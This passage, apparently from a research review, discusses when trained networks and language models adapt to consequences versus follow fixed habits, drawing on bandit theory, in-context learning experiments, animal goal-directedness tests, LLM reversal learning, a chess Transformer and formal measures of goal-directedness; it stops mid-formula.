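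Suppose that T = 100 and there is no noise, so a single trial reveals μ. The expected gain from each later pull is then

E[max(μ, 0)] = σₚ φ(1/σₚ) − Φ(−1/σₚ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution.

| Task spread, σₚ | Chance that the risky arm is better | Expected gain per later pull | Gain over 99 later pulls | After subtracting the trial's cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
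| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.42 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 39.2 | 38.2 |

At a spread of 0.5, the agent does best by not learning, even though one pull of the risky arm would show everything it needs to know. The expected gain from that pull would outweigh the expected loss only in a lifetime of at least 237 pulls. At a spread of 2, an agent that never tried the risky arm would miss out on about 38 units of reward on average.

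Noise can make learning not worthwhile even when tasks vary widely. With a spread of 2, a lifetime of 100 and noise of σₗ = 10, the formula gives a negative total for every number of trials above zero. The best of these, seven trials, loses about 0.7 on average. If the lifetime doubles to 200, ten trials bring a net gain of about 9. The formula assumes that the agent fixes n in advance, and an agent that could stop early would do somewhat better. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that hard-coded behaviours should include those that would take too long to learn, as well as those that always work.

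They then trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next in their internal activity. Each network received its previous action, its previous payoff and the time. Its weights stayed fixed during a lifetime, so any learning within that lifetime was plasticity in the biological sense. The networks showed the two regimes that the formula predicts. Where learning was worthwhile, the networks tried the risky arm, and their activity settled into one of two patterns depending on which arm was better. Where learning was not worthwhile, they chose the safe arm even in lifetimes when the risky arm was better.

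Near the boundary between tasks that favour learning and tasks that favour a fixed response, networks trained on the same tasks developed different strategies. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights on tasks for which learning was slightly better in theory. Some never pulled the risky arm, while others explored and learned. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies. The copies of BERT that scored alike on the standard test also differed in ways the test did not reveal, but in the bandit problem the theory indicates where to expect such differences.

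The learners' choices change when the risky arm's payoff changes, so their behaviour depends on how their actions affect their payoffs. They are not necessarily optimisers, since a stored rule such as "switch arms if the first few payoffs are low" could produce the same choices.

Lange and Sprekeler also trained agents in a small grid with a low reward in a fixed place and two higher rewards that moved between lifetimes. Agents trained with short lifetimes repeatedly walked to the low reward, while those trained with longer lifetimes searched for the higher ones. The agents trained with short lifetimes still went to the low reward when they had more time than in training. This behaviour was sensible in training, but with more time it earned less than searching would have.

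### Reading the prompt or relying on the weights

Ku and colleagues applied the biological theory to Transformers by varying the stability of the training environment and the reliability of the prompt. In their Omniglot task, which uses handwritten characters, each label in the prompt was correct with probability ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 the labels were no better than chance. Between training steps, each character kept its true label with probability γ and otherwise switched to the other label. They measured stability as α = 2γ − 1, which is 0 when the labels change at random and 1 when they never change.

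In a second task, the prompt contained ten points from a wave, A sin(x + φ), and the model had to predict the wave's height at another value of x. Ku and colleagues made the cues less reliable by adding noise to the points. They controlled stability by updating the amplitude and phase, written together as θ, at each training step:

θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ̃ₜ,

where θ̃ₜ is a fresh random draw.

The models were compared by a preference score, S, which is near 1 when a model relies on the prompt and near 0 when it relies on its weights. For example, S is 0.9 if a model's error is 0.1 against the prompt's answer and 0.9 against the answer stored in its weights. Because S reflects only the relative size of the two errors, a value of 0.5 could mean that the model blends the two answers or that it is equally bad at both.

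Stable environments favoured in-weights learning in both tasks. Volatile environments favoured in-context learning, provided that the cues were reliable. Biologists likewise expect fixed traits in stable environments and plastic traits in volatile environments with reliable cues.

In Omniglot, stability had little influence until it was nearly perfect, which may be because less stable labels changed before the model had been asked about them often. Each training step used 128 prompts, each asking about one of 1,623 characters, so a given character came up about once every 13 steps. At α = 0.95, a label lasts 40 steps on average, so a model would be asked about a character only about three times before its label changed. At α = 0.999, a label lasts 2,000 steps on average, long enough for about 158 questions.

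The wave task is harder to interpret because α affects the range of waves as well as stability. Averaging each new draw with the previous value narrows that range. In the long run, the variance of θ is (1 − α)/(1 + α) times that of the fresh draws, so at α = 0.8 its standard deviation is only a third of theirs. This makes a single stored wave a better guess, even apart from any gain in stability. In Lange and Sprekeler's bandit, a narrower spread of tasks can by itself make a fixed response best.

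The models also changed strategy during training. In Omniglot with perfectly stable labels, they first relied on the prompt and gradually came to rely on their weights, a shift that Ku and colleagues compare to genetic assimilation. In the wave task at α = 0.8, they began with an approximation stored in their weights and only later made good use of the prompt.

Ku and colleagues attribute the order to how hard each strategy is to learn. Copying a label from a matching picture requires only a comparison, while memorising 1,623 labels takes many examples. For the waves, memorising one curve is easy, but working out a new curve from ten points requires something like a regression algorithm. Ku and colleagues measured each strategy's difficulty as the total loss a model accumulated while training in an environment that strongly favoured that strategy. In each task, the strategy that appeared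 first was the easier one by this measure.

The experimenters tested this explanation by making memorisation easier. With 100 characters instead of 1,623, in a nearly stable environment with 95% reliable labels, models relied first on their weights and later on the prompt. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between learning difficulty and order, because they changed the difficulty directly.

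When Omniglot's labels never changed and the prompt was always right, models continued to rely on the prompt. Biologists would instead expect plasticity to erode in such an environment, because it takes resources to maintain. Ku and colleagues suggest that a Transformer may need almost no resources to maintain in-context learning, or that the labels may be too hard to memorise. Also, once a model copies correct labels almost perfectly, it makes few errors for further training to correct.

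### How in-context learning fades

Longer training might have changed that result. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models to label characters in prompts that always included correctly labelled examples of the same character. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either copy the label from the prompt or memorise it. To measure in-context learning, they randomly relabelled the characters as 0 or 1 in each test prompt, which made memorised labels useless.

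In experiments by Singh and colleagues, in-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded as the models came to rely more on their weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have seen steady improvement. They ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas earlier work with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000, before the peak, and found no decline. Ku and colleagues trained for only 50,000 steps, but that was long enough for models with less reliable prompts to switch to relying on their weights.

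The training method may matter too. In the 2023 experiments, in-context learning lasted at least until training ended when a moderate penalty discouraged large weights. Ku and colleagues used a training algorithm that typically shrinks the weights a little at each step, which could have had a similar effect. The persistence they found may therefore be due to a short training run or this shrinkage, rather than a general difference between Transformers and animals.

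Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, offer a theory of why the prompt can lose its advantage. Their simplified model contains one predictor that memorises answers and another that copies labels from the prompt, and it uses whichever has the lower expected error on each input. The memorising predictor improves with N, the number of times it has seen an input. With C possible labels, its loss exceeds the best achievable by roughly

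((C − 1)/2) × ln(N)/N.

The copying predictor's error depends on how many irrelevant labels the prompt contains, and seeing the same input more often does not remove it. Suppose there are ten labels, the best achievable loss is close to zero, and the copying predictor's loss is 0.1. The memorising predictor's loss is about 0.67 after seeing an input 20 times and falls below 0.1 after about 250 times. A model could therefore use its weights for common inputs and the prompt for rare ones. With further training, more inputs reach this threshold and in-context learning declines.

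This theory fits the experiments on skewed data. When Singh and colleagues made some characters moderately more common than others, in-context learning peaked much later, and with an extreme skew it never appeared. But the theory doesn't fully explain the original result, because both strategies could in principle have answered those prompts perfectly. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer looks up earlier parts of its prompt, never matches two pictures quite exactly, which would give memorised answers a small advantage.

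The strategy that replaces in-context learning may still depend on the prompt. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a two-layer Transformer. By the end of training, it used its weights to decide which label in the prompt was right, even if that label appeared next to the wrong picture. When the correct label was absent from the prompt, its accuracy was barely above chance. A test that only swapped the two labels would suggest that the model had memorised the answers and would miss its dependence on the prompt.

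The two strategies also shared parts. The second layer worked much the same way before and after the change, while the first layer took on a different role. In-context learning persisted when the picture in the prompt was identical to the one in the question, rather than another drawing of the same character, which is consistent with the idea that imperfect matching drives its decline.

### Evidence from larger models

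Experiments on small models can show that changing the environment is enough to change a network's strategy, because the experimenters control everything else, but they cannot show how much training a large language model would need before its strategy changed in the same way. Language also mixes stable and unstable facts. The capital of France appears many times in training data and rarely changes, while the name of a user's cat may appear only in the prompt. The theory of Chan and colleagues suggests that a model would store the capital and read the cat's name from the prompt, so one overall preference score would hide two opposite strategies.

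Some evidence comes from real language models. Chan and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to memorise certain data could reduce its in-context learning. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compared different kinds of examples in the prompts used for fine-tuning. With random or deliberately contrasting examples, models became less prone to copying labels from the prompt and instead used in-weights or in-context learning. A model that relies on its prompt may therefore only be copying from it, so a test of in-context learning needs to rule out copying.

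In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned larger models, Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or eight were from the same field as the question. Training with more documents from the question's field raised accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer, but lowered it when the test included no documents or documents that supported a wrong answer.

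This agrees with the biological prediction that informative cues encourage plasticity, a comparison that Uzunoglu and colleagues do not make. But the correct answers never changed during training, and according to the biological theory, a stable environment favours storing them. Useful prompts still led models to rely on them, as in Omniglot with perfect labels. The experiment did not vary stability, so it does not show whether frequently changing answers would have strengthened the effect.

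The explanation may again be how difficult a solution is to learn. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small models on four artificial tasks, varying the number of examples in the prompt. On tasks with strings and binary digits, more examples made the models rely more on the prompt. The models' gradients, which indicate how strongly training pushes on the weights, also became smaller on average, and the researchers took this as a sign that the examples offered an easier solution. Neither effect appeared in arithmetic with remainders. Gradient size is only an indirect measure of difficulty, but the pattern resembles what Ku and colleagues found when they reduced the number of characters.

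Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters from scratch on books, varying the context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. At every model size, accuracy on questions with no supporting documents was highest with a window of about 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) and declined with longer windows. They interpret the decline as a shift from relying on stored knowledge to relying on context. This evidence is less direct than that from the fine-tuning experiment, because a longer window changes other aspects of training as well as the amount of relevant information. All of these models are also small by current standards.

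The mixture of tasks in training can matter as much as the prompts. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) analysed training distributions with heavy tails, which give unusual tasks more weight. Heavy tails helped models identify the right task after a distribution shift, but made them generalise less well, especially when data were scarce. Training that prepares a model for unusual situations can therefore make it perform worse in familiar ones.

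## Experiments that test whether actions depend on their consequences

Training conditions affect how likely flexible behaviour is, but they do not show whether a particular model is responding to a cue, as *Daphnia* did, or to the consequences of its actions. Psychologists who study animal learning have developed experiments that distinguish the two. They call an action goal-directed if an animal performs it because it expects a certain outcome and currently wants that outcome, and a habit if the surroundings trigger it whether or not the animal wants the outcome. A habit is therefore a kind of heuristic. A goal-directed animal is not necessarily an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, since it may know what an action leads to without comparing that action with alternatives.

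### Outcome devaluation

A rat may press a lever because it wants the food pellet that follows, or because earlier pellets strengthened the response. Outcome devaluation distinguishes the two, and *Place vs. Response Learning* traces the method to work by Adams, Dickinson and colleagues in the 1980s. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the steps:

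1. The rat learns to press the lever for pellets.
2. Separately, the experimenter gives the rat pellets together with an injection that makes it ill, and the rat develops an aversion to them. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on different days.
3. The rat can press the lever again, but pressing no longer produces anything.

A goal-directed rat now presses less than the control group, while a habitual rat presses just as much, even though it would reject a pellet if one arrived. The experimenter withholds pellets in the last step because a rat that kept getting unpleasant pellets could learn to press less by trial and error.

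Illness or frustration might also make a rat press less in general. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version that controls for this. Two levers produce pellets of different flavours, and the experimenter devalues only one flavour. A goal-directed rat then favours the lever for the other flavour, while a habitual rat shows no preference.

Long practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit, but the amount of practice is not the only factor. In experiments that Bouton reviews, rats could earn pellets only while a tone sounded. They were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, whereas rats with continuous access to a rewarded lever can form a habit after about 360. When the experimenters arranged for every 30-second tone to bring a pellet, the rats formed a habit, but when only half the tones brought one, they remained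 goal-directed, even though the total number of rewards was the same. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to their actions once the reward is predictable. Biologists likewise expect stable conditions to favour fixed responses, although their theory is about evolution and Bouton's is about learning within a lifetime.

A change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a rat's habitual behaviour goal-directed again. The same animal can therefore fail a devaluation test in one setting and pass it in another.

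Passing does not prove that the animal plans. An animal could store a prediction of where each action eventually leads and combine it with the current value of each outcome:

V(a) = Σₛ M(a, s)R(s).

Here M(a, s) is the stored expectation that outcome s will follow action a, and R(s) is what s is worth now. Theorists call M a successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that values computed this way respond to devaluation, even though simple trial-and-error learning can build the stored expectations.

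Suppose the left lever opens a corridor to pellets worth 10, and the right lever opens a corridor to sugar water worth 5. If illness reduces the pellets' value to 0, the formula immediately favours the right lever. Suppose instead that the experimenter swaps the foods and shows the animal the swap by placing it directly in each corridor. A planner can work out that the right lever now leads to pellets, but an animal that relies on stored predictions will still press the left lever until it has tried the levers again. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that the early devaluation studies changed only the rewards, so either planning or stored predictions could explain their results.

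### Contingency degradation

The experimenter can also leave the reward's value alone and remove its dependence on the action. A simple measure of that dependence is

ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press).

Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses the lever and no chance otherwise, so ΔP = 0.05. The experimenter then starts delivering free pellets, with a 5% chance in every second without a press. Pressing brings pellets as often as before, but ΔP is now 0. A goal-directed rat presses less because pressing gains it nothing, while a habitual rat keeps pressing.

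In *Bidirectional coordination of actions and habits by TrkB in mice*, mice first earned pellets by poking their noses into a hole. The next day, pellets arrived at the same rate whatever the mice did. The experimenters classed mice as goal-directed if they poked less and as habitual if they kept poking at the same rate.

Free food can also reduce responding by making an animal less hungry, which would produce a false positive. The primate experiment in *Controlling one's world* controlled for this by giving the animals free juice in two kinds of session. In one, the free juice was the same as the juice they were working for, so they gained less by working. In the other, it was a different juice that was just as filling but still left them a reason to work.

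Another false positive can arise if rewards continue during the test. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* compared normal rats with rats given a drug that disrupted signalling between two brain regions. While food was still arriving, both groups reduced the action that had become pointless. When the experimenters withheld food, only the normal rats still distinguished between the actions. The treated rats could adjust to feedback, but without it they could not use what they had learned.

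### Reversal learning

In a reversal experiment, one option pays off more often than another until the experimenter swaps their payoff rates without warning. This is a weaker test of goal-directedness, because an animal that merely repeats rewarded actions will also switch eventually, as it gradually unlearns the old preference. An animal that understands that the rates sometimes swap can switch after a few losses, and Akam and colleagues cite evidence that people and monkeys do this.

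But switching after every loss would be a mistake. Suppose the better option wins 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and an animal thinks there is a 5% chance they have just swapped. A loss is four times as likely if they have swapped. One loss raises the probability of a swap to 17%, two raise it to 46% and three to 77%, so the animal should wait for the third loss before switching. A stored rule to switch after three losses in a row would produce the same choices.

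### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which planning and simple reinforcement lead to different choices trial after trial. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b otherwise, while the probabilities are reversed for B. Each state offers two more options, whose chances of paying money drift slowly.

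The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose both states seem to be worth 0.5. The person chooses A, lands unexpectedly in b and wins, which raises their estimate of b to 0.7. Someone who simply repeats whatever was rewarded will choose A again. Someone who uses the transition probabilities will calculate

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

and choose B. Researchers call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based, because the second uses a model of where each choice leads. They make the following predictions about the next trial.

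| Transition | Result | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common | No win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare | Win | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare | No win | Switch | Repeat |

The 17 participants each did 201 trials, and their choices showed a mixture of the two patterns. When Daw and colleagues fitted a combination of both strategies to these choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

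Akam and colleagues showed by simulation that some habits mimic planning in this task. They used a simplified version with only one option in each state. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped every 50 trials. In this version, an agent could learn a fixed rule: after a win in a or a loss in b, choose A; after a win in b or a loss in a, choose B. This rule produces the pattern in the table's model-based column, although the agent never predicts where its choice will lead.

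This habit can be detected because only the latest trial affects the agent's next choice, while a planner's choices reflect several earlier trials. A more sophisticated agent used its whole history of wins and losses to estimate which state was currently better, then applied a fixed rule such as "when a is better, choose A". Its choices looked much like a planner's, and it won about as often. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by fitting mathematical models of each to ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, but they warn that real data sets are usually much smaller.

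The standard analysis could also mislead when the agent used no clever strategy. In the simplified task, an ordinary model-free agent appeared to respond to rare transitions because it tended to start some kinds of trial with a stronger preference than others. Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed this error.

Akam and colleagues think it unlikely that most people in the original experiments used such habits, because they did only about 200 trials and knew the structure of the task in advance. A neural network that practises a task for millions of trials has many more chances to learn them. One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that A starts leading mostly to b. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used this design. After a reversal, a planner can update its model of the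 transitions, but the rule "after a win in a, choose A" gives the wrong answer.

### The digger wasp

The stock example of rigid behaviour is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of its burrow, goes inside as if to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In Wooldridge's 1963 version, the wasp did this forty times. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett retold the story over several decades.

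Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Fabre reported forty repetitions by one wasp in 1879, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony pulled the cricket straight in after a few tries. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American *Sphex* on three days, and it stopped repeating itself after four, four and seven displacements.

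Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test that Keijzer describes, in 1985. For each of 31 wasps, she moved the prey 15 times, to a different place each time. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested 14 wasps, four kept repeating the visit and five broke the routine. A single population, or a single wasp, could therefore have supported either conclusion.

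The visit may also be useful in normal conditions, even if it looks pointless in the experiment. Walter Teschner observed that some digger wasps use it to turn round, so they must learn a new way of getting the prey inside before they can skip it. Brockmann thought the repetition helped keep prey from getting stuck in the burrow. If a wasp does stop inspecting, that does not show that it foresees anything, since the urge to inspect may fade with repetition.

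### Reversal learning in language models

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and a preview of Gemini-3-Flash on a reversal task. The prompt described two planets, E and V, where each visit won or lost 100 gold coins and the better planet might change several times. Each model made 250 choices per run and saw all its earlier choices and results before each one. It had to answer with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing.

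The task moved between three states. In one, planet E won 80% of the time and planet V 20%. In another, the odds were reversed, and in the third, both won 50% of the time. A state ended once the model had chosen the target planet in at least seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials. In some runs the states followed a fixed cycle, and in others the next state was random. Wang and colleagues did 200 runs of each kind for each model.

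All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time. They were much less willing to switch after a loss.

| | Order of states | Switched after a loss | Trials on the old choice | Wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
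| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| Humans | – | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

A player who chose by tossing a coin would win 125 times on average, because the two planets' chances add up to 100% in every state. DeepSeek did worse than this in both conditions, which is possible because a state lasted longer when the player was choosing badly.

The other two models responded to changes in the contingency, but more slowly than people. One loss is weak evidence of a change, so their reluctance to switch is not necessarily a mistake. People switched after a loss more than twice as often as Gemini, but won barely more than Gemini did in the random-order condition. The time spent on the old choice is better evidence of rigidity. The human data seem to come from an earlier study, so small differences between people and models may be due to procedure.

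Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictability made the models more persistent, because the models stayed with the old choice for longer when the order was random. Part of this increase may come from how they measured persistence, which was by counting how long a model kept choosing whichever planet had been better in the last state with a clear winner. With random order, the task could go from "E is better" to "both are equal" and back to "E is better", and a model that stayed with E would be right but still count as persisting. By chance, about a quarter of the states in this measure would follow that pattern under random order, while none would in the fixed cycle. This would also help explain why the models won more often when the order was random.

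To investigate why the models were slow, Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to their choices. After each result r, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the chosen planet changes by

Q ← Q + η(r − Q),

where the learning rate η can differ between wins and losses. The chance of choosing that planet again is 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where D is its advantage in value over the other planet and β is how strongly the player favours the better-looking option.

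Suppose a player values one planet at 0.8 and the other at 0, and then loses on the first. With the values fitted to the fixed-order runs, the rule gives the following results.

| | Loss learning rate | β | New value of the planet | Chance of choosing it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.026 | 3.3 | 0.75 | 93% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.260 | 7.4 | 0.33 | 92% |
| Humans | 0.755 | 1.3 | −0.56 | 32% |

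DeepSeek and Gemini are about equally likely to stay, but for different reasons. DeepSeek hardly learns from the loss, while Gemini learns from it but still strongly favours the planet that looks slightly better. Wang and colleagues caution that these numbers describe behaviour within one family of learning rules, and that another rule might explain the same choices differently.

OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and models that can reason in writing may adapt faster. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) revisited an experiment in which people, too, kept pursuing a goal long after a better one had become available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed fewer goals than people and was less efficient at choosing the best alternative when it abandoned a goal.

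### A chess model in unfamiliar positions

The models in the planet task could learn from wins and losses, but a model that gets no feedback has to handle a new situation using only what it learned in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. The training data contained about 528 million positions, each paired with Stockfish's preferred move. The Transformer received one position at a time and answered with a move, and nothing forced the move to be legal.

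Mészáros and colleagues removed from the training data every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and every position where one player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on these positions and on others it had never seen, including positions from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game. Positions in the most extreme set had up to 15 white knights, more than any real game could produce.

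| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The model had clearly learned rules for moving pieces that apply well beyond its training data, but its performance at choosing good moves fell much further than its performance at following those rules. The high top-ten score in Chess960 is little evidence of good choices, because Stockfish and the model both ignored one-square pawn moves at the start, which left only 12 moves. A random choice among those would be in the top ten 83% of the time.

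The scores also depend on how many good moves a position offers. On puzzles with a single good move, the model found it 70.5% of the time in familiar kinds of position and 67.7% of the time in unfamiliar ones. It made only four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles, each time moving a piece that was shielding its own king. A player has to consider what the opponent could do next to see that such a move is illegal, but the model got this right in 338 of the 342 cases where it came up.

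Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six players in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Both games have the same rules and aim, so a player that searches needs no new knowledge to cope with the shuffled pieces. We would expect this drop if the model relied partly on patterns from ordinary openings. But against people and other programs on the website Lichess, its ratings were similar, at about 1,550 in standard chess and 1,571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces handicaps both sides.

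The Horde variant changes the game more, because White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The model still made legal moves 94.7% of the time as White and 97.2% as Black, but it finished last in the tournament and ranked above only 8.4% of Horde players on Lichess. It won 31 of 250 games as White. The paper reports 76 wins as Black, but the results table implies about 45, and 76 appears to be the total for both colours.

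Horde is poor evidence about whether the model searches, because nothing in the model's input indicated that Black's aim had changed. A planner with the wrong objective fails at Horde just as a set of memorised patterns does. Ordinary Stockfish, which does search, cannot play Horde, so the experimenters had to use a version built for chess variants.

### Devaluation and contingency tests on AI systems

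Outcome devaluation has the same difficulty. A rat that falls ill after eating pellets comes to dislike them, but a trained maze agent with fixed weights and no reward information in its input cannot learn that doors have become worthless. It will keep going to them even if it plans every step. Changing the walls is therefore a fairer test for this agent than changing the reward.

Language models can learn from their prompts that an outcome has lost its value, so devaluation tests make sense for them, but few researchers seem to have run these or contingency degradation tests on them. A related experiment, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), gave seven models pairs of prompts for the same task, such as writing an essay or translating a text. The prompts in each pair differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, for example how many lives it would save in a given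 country. Judges who could not see these consequences compared the two pieces of work. The paper found that the outcomes the models preferred did not reliably act as incentives. However, the consequences were hypothetical, and a model might have tried equally hard for both.

A language model's training data can create another kind of false positive. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. None had ruled out that the model was merely continuing a familiar kind of text. In one of these studies, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about a traumatic event and fell after it read a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person would score, and all three predicted the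 direction and size of both changes. A model that reads "the pellets now make you ill" could likewise be continuing the story in the usual way.

Schulz and Scheuber recommend letting a model discover changes through the results of its own actions rather than describing them to it. Suppose an agent can consult two databases for its reports, and in a separate task it discovers that the figures in one are corrupt. The experimenter then records which database it consults while both return nothing, just as the pellets are withheld from the rat. For contingency tests, they suggest a control copy that takes the same actions and receives the same rewards, so that the only difference is whether the rewards depend on the actions.

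### Interpreting a pass or a failure

If an agent passes a well-controlled devaluation test, its choice depends in some way on what the action leads to and what that outcome is now worth, not just on a cue. The agent may still be using stored predictions or a rule it learned from many similar episodes. Both explanations become less likely if it also adapts to a change that breaks the regularities of training, such as reversing where each action leads. Passing the devaluation test also supports the limited prediction that the agent will adjust when that consequence changes under similar conditions.

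A failure supports the forecast that the agent will persist, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent pursuing the goal may still fail consistently because it lacks the ability. Failure also doesn't always come from too much practice. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31.

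A behavioural test alone can also miss information that an agent represents but does not act on. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) found that language-model agents could internally represent the values of their options and still choose a worse one. Steering Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with these internal values raised its average reward in a simulated online shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

Even if an agent passes every such test, we can't tell which consequence matters to it. If all the doors are red, an agent that pursues red objects will do as well on these tests as one that pursues doors.

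## Scores of goal-directedness

A devaluation test covers only one action and one consequence. Other researchers have tried to measure how well a goal explains a system's behaviour as a whole. Most start from Dennett's view that we are justified in saying a system has a goal when assuming so helps us predict what it will do. On this view, we can say a chess program wants to protect its queen if that assumption helps us predict its moves, whatever its code looks like. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so a system can have a goal in Dennett's sense without being an optimiser in theirs.

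### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) argues for defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This criterion is stricter than asking whether assuming a goal predicts the system's behaviour well. For example, if a rock is the right size to block a pipe, assuming that it wants to stop the water predicts its behaviour well. But the rock is not an agent under the stricter criterion, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

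Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right and moves that way 75% of the time, but otherwise slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and choosing left wins it with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to left meets the criterion.

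A further experiment can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets cheese. A mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, while one that wants to be in the right-hand square for its own sake will keep adjusting.

Thermostats and trained policies are harder to classify. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will make a cold room colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They likewise count reinforcement learning (training by reward) as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A frozen language model might still qualify if it can read about the new ice in its prompt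 and change its choice. It could do this using a stored rule for each kind of ice, so a system can meet even this criterion without searching.

The philosopher Matthew Tugby argues that definitions of this "what would happen if" kind are hard to keep free of counterexamples, circularity and triviality. The condition that the mouse must be aware of the change could make this definition circular. Kenton and colleagues suggest avoiding this by letting the mouse learn about the new ice from repeated trials.

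### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The causal criterion gives only a yes or a no. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a continuous score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They begin with a utility function, U, which gives a value to each outcome, and predict how a system pursuing it would behave. Such a system may be more or less competent, so for each average utility that a policy could achieve, they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of success.

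For a single decision, these policies all have the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(βU(a, s)) / Σ exp(βU(a′, s)),

where s is the situation, a is the action, U(a, s) is the action's expected utility and the sum covers all available actions. The number β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 the actions are random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The score of an observed policy π is then

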